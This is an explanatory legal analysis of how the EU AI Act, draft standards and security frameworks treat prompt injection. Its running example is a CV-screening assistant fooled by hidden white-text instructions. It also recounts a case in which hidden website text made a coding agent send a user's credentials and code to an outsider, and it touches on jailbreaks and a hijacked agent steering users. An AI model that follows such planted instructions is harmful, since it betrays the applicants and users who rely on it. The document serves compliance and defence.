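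The Act doesn't define "appropriate". Recital 74, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the Act, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A vendor therefore doesn't have to meet a standard that no developer can meet. But a defence that was adequate in 2025 may no longer be enough in 2028 if competitors have adopted a better one.

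**Paragraph 2** requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and "other relevant performance metrics". It doesn't mention cybersecurity by name, but those other metrics could include resistance to attack.

**Paragraph 3** requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. This figure could mislead an employer. If the assistant agreed with experienced recruiters on 92% of CVs without hidden instructions, its declared accuracy would be 92% even if it followed any hidden instruction in a CV.

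**Paragraph 4**, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Providers can use backups or fail-safe plans, and recital 75 gives the example of a system that safely stops when it detects an anomaly. The CV assistant could stop scoring an application and send it to a recruiter whenever the extracted text differs from the visible page.

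Because this paragraph doesn't require an attacker, it plausibly covers the applicant who unknowingly uses a template with hidden text.

Paragraph 4 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. If the CV assistant learned from past hiring decisions, an applicant who cheated successfully could become one of its examples of a good candidate.

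**Paragraph 5** covers cybersecurity and is the most relevant to prompt injection. It requires resilience against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

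- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which manipulates ready-made components used in training;
- adversarial examples or model evasion, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

The words "where appropriate" apply to this list of measures, not to the duty of resilience in the paragraph's first sentence. A vendor that never trains a model could reasonably omit protection for training data, but it couldn't use them to excuse a product with no protection against outsiders. The list does not name prompt injection, so it is open to dispute whether the paragraph covers an instruction hidden in a CV.

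The five verbs also matter because a vendor that can't reliably prevent an injection may still be able to detect one afterwards, correct the ranking and stop the same trick from working again.

Recital 76, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes the provider responsible for suitable security measures, which should take account of the underlying computer infrastructure as well as the model. For the CV assistant, that infrastructure could include the program that extracts text from PDFs.

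*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and notes that earlier research paid them little attention. One difficulty is that paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidents, while paragraph 5 requires them to be resilient to attacks, without that qualification. Read literally, the stricter duty would apply to the problem that engineers are less able to solve. A more moderate reading is possible because paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level".

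High-risk AI systems covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of software and connected devices, have another way to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 77*, they can demonstrate compliance by meeting that law's essential requirements. The provider still has to meet the AI Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness. Under Recital 77, the cybersecurity risk assessment should also consider attacks specific to AI.

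### Before the product goes on sale

Article 15 describes the result a provider must achieve. Other articles require the provider to look for the risk, test its defences and explain any risk that remains.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the AI system as intended, and must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines this misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, according to law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

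A recruiter who uploads a CV with a hidden line is using the assistant as intended, so the risk belongs in the ordinary assessment. The vendor doesn't need to decide whether the applicant is "misusing" the product. Zhang and colleagues' study of real CVs would also make it hard for the vendor to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

Article 9 requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce each risk through design, as far as technically feasible. The provider must then add controls for risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. So if a vendor could detect hidden text by comparing the extracted text with the visible page, it can't just warn recruiters about hidden text instead. The remaining risk must be acceptable.

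The provider must also test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The vendor's rule in the ISO/IEC 42001 example, which allowed two successes in 100 planted instructions, is one such threshold. Article 9 requires the threshold to suit the product's purpose. If the vendor allowed 40 successes, an authority could argue that this was unsuitable for a tool that affects people's careers.

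**Article 11** requires technical documentation before the product goes on sale. Annex IV lists its contents, which include a description of the cybersecurity measures, the metrics used to measure robustness, the test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and retain it for ten years after the product goes on the market. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lets smaller companies supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, but they must still achieve the same level of resilience.

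**Article 12** requires the system to record events automatically, so that the provider can identify risks and monitor how the product works. It doesn't specifically require a CV assistant to save the text behind each score. But a log of only scores and times would be of little use in investigating an injection, because it wouldn't show what the model processed. The provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, so an attack discovered a year later may leave no evidence unless the provider keeps them longer.

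**Article 13** partly makes up for the narrow accuracy figure in Article 15. It requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, along with known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. If the vendor finds that a visible instruction still raises scores in one of ten test CVs, the employer needs to know before it decides how many applications a person should read.

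**Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. A button to overrule the ranking is of little use to a recruiter who has no sign that the ranking is suspect. Showing the passage behind each score would help.

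### Monitoring after the sale

Attackers will invent new methods after the vendor finishes its tests. **Article 72** therefore requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform in use. The CV vendor could look for sudden changes in scores, rerun its tests with planted instructions each month and ask customers to report suspicious applications. If one employer found instructions hidden in applicants' photographs, the vendor could check whether the same method worked on its other customers' systems.

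The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus instead requires it to adopt guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Providers can therefore adapt their plans to their products, but they could also write plans that hardly mention attacks.

**Article 73** requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. The European Commission's announcement of draft guidance, *AI Act* (2025), says reporting should help authorities detect risks early and act quickly. According to the law firm Jones Walker, providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but the deadline can be as short as two days, with shorter limits for deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and widespread infringements.

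After reporting, the provider must investigate and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authority, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that wants to block an attack immediately should therefore report it first and keep a copy of the affected version.

### When is an injection a serious incident?

The definition depends on the harm. As Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act shows, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

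- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters for AI systems that advise people. If a hospital's high-risk triage assistant followed a planted instruction and a nurse relied on its answer, the nurse's involvement would not by itself exclude the case from the definition.

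For the CV assistant, the third result is the most likely. The table applies the definition to several possible injections.

| What the injection causes | Is it a serious incident? |
|---|---|
| The assistant flags the hidden line and ignores it | No, because none of the four harms follows |
| One applicant rises in the ranking and another misses an interview | Probably not, unless the result also breaches a law that protects fundamental rights |
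| The assistant marks down applicants of one ethnic origin | Probably yes, if the employer's decisions then breach EU equality law |
| The assistant sends applicants' details to an outsider | Yes, if the leak involves a breach of data protection duties, such as inadequate security |
| An agent deletes an employer's only copy of valuable records | Possibly, if the loss amounts to serious harm to property |

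The second row is the ordinary CV attack. Losing an interview to a cheat is unfair, but it doesn't automatically involve a breach of equality or data protection law. The vendor might therefore find hundreds of successful injections without having to report any of them, though it would still have to deal with them under Articles 9, 15 and 72.

This threshold also limits what authorities can learn from incident reports under Article 73, which are likely to have the same gaps as OWASP's incident record. To find out how often prompt injection succeeds, an authority would have to ask providers for their monitoring data.

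The Commission's draft guidance, published in September 2025, covers what counts as a serious incident. According to Latham & Watkins, another law firm, it also includes a reporting template and explains how Article 73 interacts with other reporting laws. For example, the leak of applicants' details might require a separate report to a data protection authority.

### The model underneath the product

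The vendor of the CV assistant depends on another company's language model, and the Act has different rules for such general-purpose models. These models can perform many kinds of task, and developers can build them into many products. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is powerful enough to belong in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

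Article 55 requires suppliers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Adversarial testing can include prompt injection, but its legal purpose is to find systemic risks. A supplier could test extensively whether its model helps people build biological weapons without ever testing whether hidden instructions in CVs affect how the model ranks them.

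The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives suppliers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories commit to safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and other adversarial pressure, and to protecting their models from theft. These measures can make a model safer, but they don't establish that a product built on it can safely read documents from untrusted sources.

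The Code also has limited legal effect. The Omnibus notes that codes of practice don't create a presumption of conformity, although suppliers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. In any case, a supplier's signature can't show that the CV vendor has met Article 15.

Prompt injection arguably deserves to be taken more seriously under Article 55, because a weakness in one popular model could affect thousands of products at once, and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm that spreads at scale through the supply chain. But the risk must also arise from the model's most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market. An attack that lets an agent break into many companies' systems is much more likely to qualify as a systemic risk than one that alters a single ranking.

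The vendor can still expect some help from its supplier. Article 53 requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give developers documentation that helps them understand a model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the types and maximum size of inputs, the technical requirements for integration and information about the training data, but not a success rate for prompt injection. Some free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose systemic risk, so a vendor that uses one may have to do more of its own research.

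Article 25 also requires the vendor and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the vendor needs. The vendor could use this agreement to obtain the supplier's injection test results, early access to new versions and notice before the supplier withdraws an old one. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine.

### Fines

Eduverse gives the following maximum fines, based on the consolidated text of 27 July 2026:

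| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited AI practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most duties of providers and deployers, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information given to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breaches by suppliers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

The higher of the two amounts normally applies. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for breaching the duties on high-risk systems. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies, so a small vendor with a turnover of €40 million could be fined up to €1.2 million. The Omnibus extended this lower limit to "small mid-cap" companies, which are too large to count as medium-sized.

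These figures are maximums. Member states write the detailed penalty rules, which can also include warnings, and the penalties must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. One successful injection doesn't automatically lead to a fine, because Article 15 doesn't require a system to withstand every attack. A vendor that tested its product, fixed a weakness promptly and told its customers about the remaining risks would be in a much better position than one that had never tested for hidden instructions.

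A national authority would normally supervise the CV vendor. If the model supplier sold a CV assistant based on its own model, the Commission's AI Office would supervise it instead. The AI Office can order companies to give it access to their systems and can impose daily penalties on those that don't cooperate.

### Start dates and older products

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first date, and postponed both:

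- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment;
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities responsible for applying the rules were late. The Omnibus left the text of Article 15 unchanged. The duties on suppliers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those suppliers since August 2026.

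The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so they formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But they apply to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. So the CV vendor probably has no duty to report incidents under the Act until December 2027.

If the vendor lawfully puts its assistant on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. According to recital 39, the vendor can continue selling the same type and model to new customers after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

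This exemption could discourage security improvements. A vendor that redesigned its assistant so that one model read the CVs and another ranked them might bring the product under Article 15, while a competitor that kept a weaker design would remain exempt. The incentive may not last long, because suppliers regularly retire old language models and a replacement could count as a significant change. Until then, an employer that wants Article 15's protections for an older product can write equivalent requirements into its contract with the vendor.

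## Does the AI Act's wording cover prompt injection?

Article 15 probably covers an instruction hidden in a CV, but a vendor facing a fine would have some arguments against that reading. The article doesn't use the term "prompt injection". A court is unlikely to settle the question soon, because the duties on recruitment tools don't start until December 2027.

Part of Article 15's list of attacks is older than the term "prompt injection". The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already listed data poisoning, inputs designed to cause a mistake, and model flaws. Parliament and the Council expanded the list before they adopted the Act in 2024, and they left Article 15 unchanged when they amended the Act in 2026. The list reads as non-exhaustive because paragraph 5 only requires technical solutions to "include, where appropriate" measures against the listed attacks, and Nolte and colleagues read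 it the same way. A vendor could argue that Parliament and the Council had two chances to add prompt injection and chose not to, but that argument would be strong only if the list were closed.

### An input that causes a "mistake"

Paragraph 5 describes adversarial examples and model evasion as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The applicant designed the white line for the model to read, so the dispute is over whether the model makes a mistake when it follows it.

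The vendor could argue that the wording doesn't cover prompt injection, because the model made no mistake. Its developer trained it to follow instructions, and it followed one in its input. The employer could answer that the assistant's purpose is to rank people by their suitability for the post. If it ranks a candidate first when experienced recruiters would rank them 200th, it has made a mistake by the measure the vendor uses to declare its accuracy. The employer has the better argument, because an image classifier that mislabels an altered photograph is also doing what its training led it to do, and that counts as a mistake under the Act.

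The argument is weaker for agents. *Regulating AI Agents*, a 2026 legal analysis, points out that accuracy requires a standard of correctness, which many agents' tasks lack. Its example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. If a hidden instruction led that agent to favour one household, an official might still be able to defend the result. The paper also describes a hijacked agent that advises on health or money and gradually steers the user through emphasis and framing, even though its individual answers remain helpful and need not be wrong.

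Security engineers wouldn't normally call the white line an adversarial example. MITRE lists its methods for crafting adversarial data under predictive AI, and prompt injection under generative and agentic AI. But the Act's explanation of the term is broader than the engineers' usage. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) extracts a list of risks from Articles 9 to 15, and those from paragraph 5 include "adversarial input", which easily covers a planted instruction.

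### A "model flaw"

Paragraph 5's list ends with "model flaws", and a language model's inability to separate instructions from data is a flaw in the everyday sense. Nolte and colleagues consider the term vague. If it covered every weakness an attacker can exploit, it would also cover adversarial examples, and listing them separately would have been unnecessary.

The Act's wording is also awkward because it lists "model flaws" alongside attacks and inputs, and a flaw is neither. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* avoids this problem by recording the risk as "exploitation of model flaws", which is something an attacker does.

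Paragraph 5 calls for measures to "resolve" the listed problems only where appropriate, so it can apply even if the vendor also objects that nobody can resolve this one. A vendor that can't remove the flaw can still detect attacks and limit their effects. "Model flaws" is therefore a reasonable fallback when it is hard to identify a mistake, such as when an agent sends a confidential file to a stranger.

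### The general duty in paragraph 5

The first sentence of paragraph 5 is simpler to apply because it doesn't require deciding whether the model made a mistake. It requires resilience against attempts to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The white line is an attempt to alter an output. The sentence refers to vulnerabilities of the system, so it also covers the program that extracts invisible text from a PDF.

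*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) paraphrases Article 15 as a rule about attempts at adversarial manipulation, and it calls an injection "precisely such an attempt" when an agent reads malicious content. The paraphrase leaves out the condition that the attempt must come from an unauthorised third party. *Regulating AI Agents* also finds the Article 15 paragraph broad enough to cover many kinds of manipulation, although it considers the list of attacks poorly suited to agents.

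The Act's purpose also supports this reading. Under a narrower reading, the vendor might have to protect its training data, which applicants can't reach, but not the CV text that every applicant controls.

The vendor's best reply is that penalties need a clear legal basis, so an authority shouldn't fine it for failing to stop an attack the law doesn't name. This argument is somewhat persuasive against a very broad reading of "model flaws", but much less so against the first sentence, because a competent developer would recognise it as describing the best-known attack on language-model applications.

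An authority loses little by relying on the general duty. The five kinds of measure in paragraph 5 expressly apply only to the listed attacks, but the paragraph separately requires solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. A vendor would struggle to justify a solution that included no measures to detect injections.

### Robustness under paragraph 4

A hidden instruction could also count as one of the errors, faults or inconsistencies that paragraph 4 covers. Nolte and colleagues assign accidental causes to paragraph 4 and deliberate ones to paragraph 5. On that reading, the white line would fall under paragraph 5, and hidden text in a template that someone used innocently would fall under paragraph 4.

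*Regulating AI Agents* uses "robustness" more broadly, to include resistance to users or third parties who deliberately try to bypass a system's safeguards. It calls this "adversarial robustness" and quotes paragraph 5 when discussing it, so the disagreement is partly about vocabulary. Nolte and colleagues' division fits the text better, because paragraph 5 would be largely redundant if paragraph 4 already covered deliberate attacks.

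The remedies associated with paragraph 4 also do little against an injection. A backup copy of the same model would probably follow the same hidden instruction. A safeguard that withholds low-confidence scores wouldn't help if the model's confidence were high. Still, *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds that the definition of robustness and the related provisions are still underspecified, so a court could read paragraph 4 more broadly.

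The choice of paragraph affects the vendor's records. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist with separate entries for a numerical robustness threshold and for cybersecurity indicators and thresholds. Another entry covers whether the cybersecurity measures affect the Act's other requirements. Under Nolte and colleagues' division, the vendor would record tests of planted instructions under cybersecurity and tests of faulty templates under robustness. But the same hidden text could appear in a CV by design or by accident, and the assistant can't determine which, so the vendor needs a defence that works in both cases.

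### Who is an "unauthorised third party"?

The vendor could argue that the applicant is authorised because the employer invites applicants to upload CVs. On that reading, "unauthorised" means lacking permission to provide input, and paragraph 5 doesn't cover the white line. But the paragraph does cover it if "unauthorised" means lacking permission to change how the system behaves, because the employer didn't invite applicants to dictate the ranking.

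The grammar slightly favours the vendor, since "unauthorised" describes the person, not the alteration. The rest of paragraph 5 favours the employer, because it would not cover many of the attacks it lists if permission to submit an input made a person authorised. For example, someone who uploads an altered photograph to a website that asks for photographs has permission to provide input, yet this is an ordinary way to deliver an adversarial example. Confidentiality attacks can also work through a system's normal answers.

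CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the May draft of the cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, gives this reading some support. Its definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious third parties", a phrase taken from recital 76. "Malicious" describes a person's intent, whatever access they have. The word creates a different difficulty, because an applicant who wants an interview may not mean any harm. The draft's introduction keeps the Act's word, "unauthorized", so the draft probably isn't meant to change the test.

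A permitted user who injects directly is a harder case. Suppose one of the employer's recruiters tells the assistant to rank a cousin first, whatever the CV contains. The employer hasn't authorised this, but the recruiter operates the assistant on the employer's behalf, so the term "third party" doesn't fit well and paragraph 5 probably doesn't apply. The vendor may still have to address the risk under Article 9, which covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. A court could also treat the injection as a robustness problem arising from interaction with a person.

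Jailbreaks raise the same problem. Nolte and colleagues place them closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, which makes sense because a jailbreak is deliberate. But the person attempting one is often a permitted user, and paragraph 5 applies only if that user counts as an unauthorised third party.

Some direct injections are easier to classify. If the vendor adds a chatbot that interviews applicants, an applicant might type an instruction to award full marks. The applicant uses the system directly but works for neither the vendor nor the employer, so paragraph 5 should apply as it does to the white line. The third-party test depends more on the attacker's relationship to the employer than on whether the injection is direct or indirect.

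### How the draft standard defines the attacks

CEN and CENELEC name prompt injection and treat it as an attack. They define direct prompt injection as giving the system crafted input that contains instructions, and indirect prompt injection as embedding the instructions in data that the system later processes. Under both definitions, the attacker must aim to influence the system's behaviour "contrary to its intended use". The white line is therefore an indirect prompt injection, whether or not the model makes a mistake.

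The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" that produces significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This is narrower than the Act's description, which has no size limit. One sentence of white text in a two-page CV might count as small, although the draft's own example is artificial noise that misleads an image-recognition system. A CV full of instructions would not meet the draft's definition.

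The draft defines model evasion much more broadly, as any attack that can alter a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, which plainly includes the white line. Article 15 names model evasion alongside adversarial examples, so this definition gives an authority another reason to treat the CV attack as one of the attacks the article lists.

The draft also extends the term "data poisoning", which the Act uses for manipulation of the training data set, to cover data that a system retrieves or uses while running. A CV with a hidden instruction could therefore count as poisoned data if the vendor stored it in a searchable collection and the assistant later retrieved it. The definition is awkward because it begins with data used to train the model and then adds data that may never train it. A standard also can't change the Act's own description, so an authority would do better to rely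 on the general duty in this case.

The draft's structure fits the view that the Act's list is open. It has separate clauses on data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, which match the list in paragraph 5. It then adds a clause on threats to generative AI, including language models.

### The same attack under different definitions

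The draft is one of several sources a vendor might use to decide what counts as prompt injection, and their definitions differ.

| Source | Are jailbreaks included? | Can the user be the attacker? | Injection through images or memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 (2026) | Yes, as a kind of direct injection | Yes, and the input need not be hostile | Includes both |
| MITRE ATLAS | No, they have a separate entry | Yes, in direct injection | Includes images; documents planted in a retrieval database also have their own entry |
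| NIST's attack taxonomy (2025) | Yes, as direct attacks | Yes, in direct injection | Direct or indirect according to who supplied the input |
| CEN and CENELEC, prEN 18282 (draft, 2026) | Not by name, but many would fit the definition of direct injection | Yes, in direct injection | Not by name, but both fit if the data contains instructions |

OWASP's definition of prompt injection covers input from legitimate users as well as malicious actors, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It doesn't require the input to contain an instruction, but the draft standard's definition does. This difference could greatly change a count of attacks on hiring tools. Zhang and colleagues found hidden injections in roughly 2,000 real CVs. OWASP's definition could include every one that affected the model in an unintended way, while the draft's definition of prompt injection would include fewer than 200, because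 the rest contained no instruction.

A case involving Antigravity, Google's AI agent for writing software, shows how one incident can receive different labels. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a November 2025 account of the case by the security company PromptArmor. Hidden instructions in a website made the agent collect a user's credentials and code and send them to an outsider.

Under ATLAS, the website's text is an indirect prompt injection. It doesn't fit the entry for RAG poisoning, which covers content planted in data that a retrieval system has indexed. The text is also an indirect prompt injection under prEN 18282, but there it is arguably data poisoning too, because the agent used it while running. An authority that counted poisoning incidents by the draft's definition could include this case, while a security team using ATLAS would record only a prompt injection.

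Article 15 would apply to such an agent only if it were a high-risk system. Writing code isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses, but ranking CVs is, and an employer could ask a general-purpose agent to do that. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials indicate that customers could foreseeably use the agent for recruitment.

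## Provider and deployer duties, and where the frameworks conflict

Article 15 binds providers, so if it covers the white line in the CV, the vendor has to make the assistant resilient to that line. The employer's duties are in Article 26, which doesn't mention resilience or cybersecurity. For recruitment tools, those duties also start on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

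### The employer's duties under Article 26

The European Commission's help site for the Act reproduces the article in full. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the employer must:

- use the assistant in line with the vendor's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
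- monitor the assistant and pass relevant information to the vendor;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using the assistant to assess them.

The duty on input data probably doesn't require employers to screen CVs for hidden text, because an employer controls the job description but not what applicants put in their CVs. The oversight duty is more useful here, because a recruiter who has never heard of hidden instructions arguably lacks the competence to oversee a tool that may follow them.

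If the employer has reason to think that the assistant may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when recruiters follow the vendor's instructions, it must also tell the vendor and the market surveillance authority, and stop using the assistant. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the vendor, and then the authority. If one applicant cheats and gains a few places, the employer would normally only need to tell the vendor, but an injected instruction that made the assistant mark down women would be a reason to switch it off.

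Article 26 doesn't require the employer to test the assistant with planted instructions before using it. But it does require the employer to follow the vendor's instructions for use, and these can add duties. If they tell recruiters to read every CV in which the assistant detects hidden text, an employer that skips this step breaks the law. The vendor can't use its instructions to leave the employer to deal with prompt injection alone, because it has its own design duties under Article 9.

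IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisation will need evidence of how it uses, monitors and logs each system, and of how it escalates problems. Employers may assume that none of this concerns them, but the article, written by someone who helps deployers prepare for the Act, calls "That is the vendor's job" a misconception.

Article 27, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, gives public employers additional duties. A city council would have to assess the assistant's impact on fundamental rights before first using it and notify the authority of the results, while a private retailer would not. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that member states may also give workers stronger protection when employers use AI.

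### When the employer becomes a provider

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives three situations in which the law treats a deployer as a provider:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

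The employer would then take on all the vendor's duties for that system, including resilience under Article 15, a quality management system and a conformity assessment. The vendor would no longer be the system's provider but would have to help the employer. Since the Omnibus, this help expressly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The vendor's record of which planted instructions had worked would fit that description well.

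An employer can also become a provider without buying a CV-screening product. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that connects a general-purpose assistant to its own CV-ranking tool. The company becomes a provider because it has given the assistant a high-risk purpose. Under this rule, the assistant's supplier doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

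CERRE finds it less clear whether the use is high-risk when recruiters rank candidates themselves but ask a general assistant to summarise CVs. An instruction hidden in a CV could distort a summary as easily as a score. But if this use isn't high-risk, Article 15 doesn't require anyone to make the assistant resilient to such attacks.

### Would a new tool, data source or system prompt be enough?

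A change is a substantial modification if it wasn't foreseen or planned in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the assessment covered. Drawing on the Commission's Blue Guide to product rules, CERRE also gives a rule of thumb that a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, either creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and calls for new protective measures.

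The Cyber Resilience Act defines the term in much the same way, and in its draft guidance on that law the Commission asks whether a software update introduces new threat vectors or enables new attack scenarios. Those questions apply well to prompt injection. CERRE's list of changes that may affect compliance includes external tools, additional data sources and system prompts that unlock new capabilities, but the outcome in each case depends on what the vendor assessed.

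Suppose the employer connects the assistant to its email system so that the assistant can reject low scorers automatically. A hidden line that could previously change a score can now cause a rejection that no recruiter has seen. Adding the connection is probably a substantial modification if the vendor assessed only the scoring, but it is not one if the vendor supplied the connection and included it in the assessment.

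A new data source matters most when strangers can write to it. If the assistant starts opening applicants' portfolio websites, an applicant can add an instruction after a recruiter has checked the page. That change could well be substantial. Connecting the employer's own table of salary grades would give applicants no new way to insert instructions. In CERRE's example, a retailer feeds performance reviews and attendance records into a CV-screening system to assess staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE considers this likely to be substantial if the assessment didn't anticipate it, partly because the purpose has changed too.

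Most edits to a system prompt wouldn't qualify. Asking the assistant to look for a forklift licence, for example, is ordinary use. Deleting the vendor's instruction to treat CVs as untrusted data might qualify, because it could weaken the resilience the vendor tested. CERRE leaves open whether an HR department's changes qualify if it alters the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings. The vendor can prevent many disputes over such changes by assessing a wide range of settings at the start.

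Adding a defence should carry less legal risk for an employer. If the employer runs each PDF through a separate program that removes hidden text before upload, it hasn't changed the assistant. Under the Blue Guide's rule of thumb, a change that only lowers risk isn't substantial, but a filter inside the assistant is harder to classify because it might also discard legitimate text. The AI Office was still preparing guidelines when CERRE published its analysis in June 2026, so the employer should ask for written confirmation of which changes the vendor's assessment covers.

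### What each framework asks of the employer

The table covers an employer that buys the CV assistant and doesn't become its provider. The OWASP column includes OWASP's other guides as well as the Top 10. For ISO/IEC 42001, "required" means necessary for certification, and "recommended" includes Annex A controls that an organisation may exclude if it gives reasons.

| Task | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
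|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Recommended | Recommended, for components | Recommended | Recommended, for each system's resources | Absent |
| Threat model | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Required, as a risk assessment | Absent |
| Input handling | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended, as data quality | Required only for data the employer controls |
| Permissions | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Absent | Absent |
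| Human approval | Recommended, for high-risk actions | Recommended, for agents' actions | Recommended, as oversight | Recommended, as oversight | Required, as oversight |
| Testing | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Absent |
| Logging | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Required |
| Incident response | Recommended | Absent | Recommended | Required, as corrective action | Required |

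The Act's requirements for the employer mostly concern a system already in use. An employer could meet them without modelling threats, testing the assistant or limiting its permissions, unless the vendor's instructions require these steps. No framework in the table requires the employer to restrict permissions, although OWASP relies heavily on this control for agents. The employer can still restrict them, and a contract can require the vendor to make that possible.

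### What the published mappings show

A crosswalk matches the parts of one framework with those of another, which can save an employer from writing the same record twice. Microsoft supplied the crosswalk between NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, according to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*. NIST staff review submissions before posting them, but NIST warns that a listing implies neither endorsement nor comprehensive coverage.

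For example, the mapping hosted by NIST matches Measure 2.7, on security and resilience, with seven items in ISO/IEC 42001, including roles, design documentation and data for development. The seven leave out verification and validation, the item on testing, although the mapping uses it for reliability and safety. An employer that followed only the security row could have documents for all seven items without having tested how its system handles a planted instruction.

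The mapping's inventory row is also a loose match, because NIST's outcome concerns a list of the organisation's AI systems, while the corresponding ISO items concern the data, tools, computing resources and people that a system uses. The mapping also has some labelling errors, such as calling item B.2.2 "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another. Microsoft worked from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, so an employer should check each match against the published standard.

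The appendix to OWASP's 2026 list links each of the ten risks to other frameworks, according to Cyber Security News. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the links cover nine external frameworks and taxonomies. OWASP then released a separate crosswalk of industry frameworks in September.

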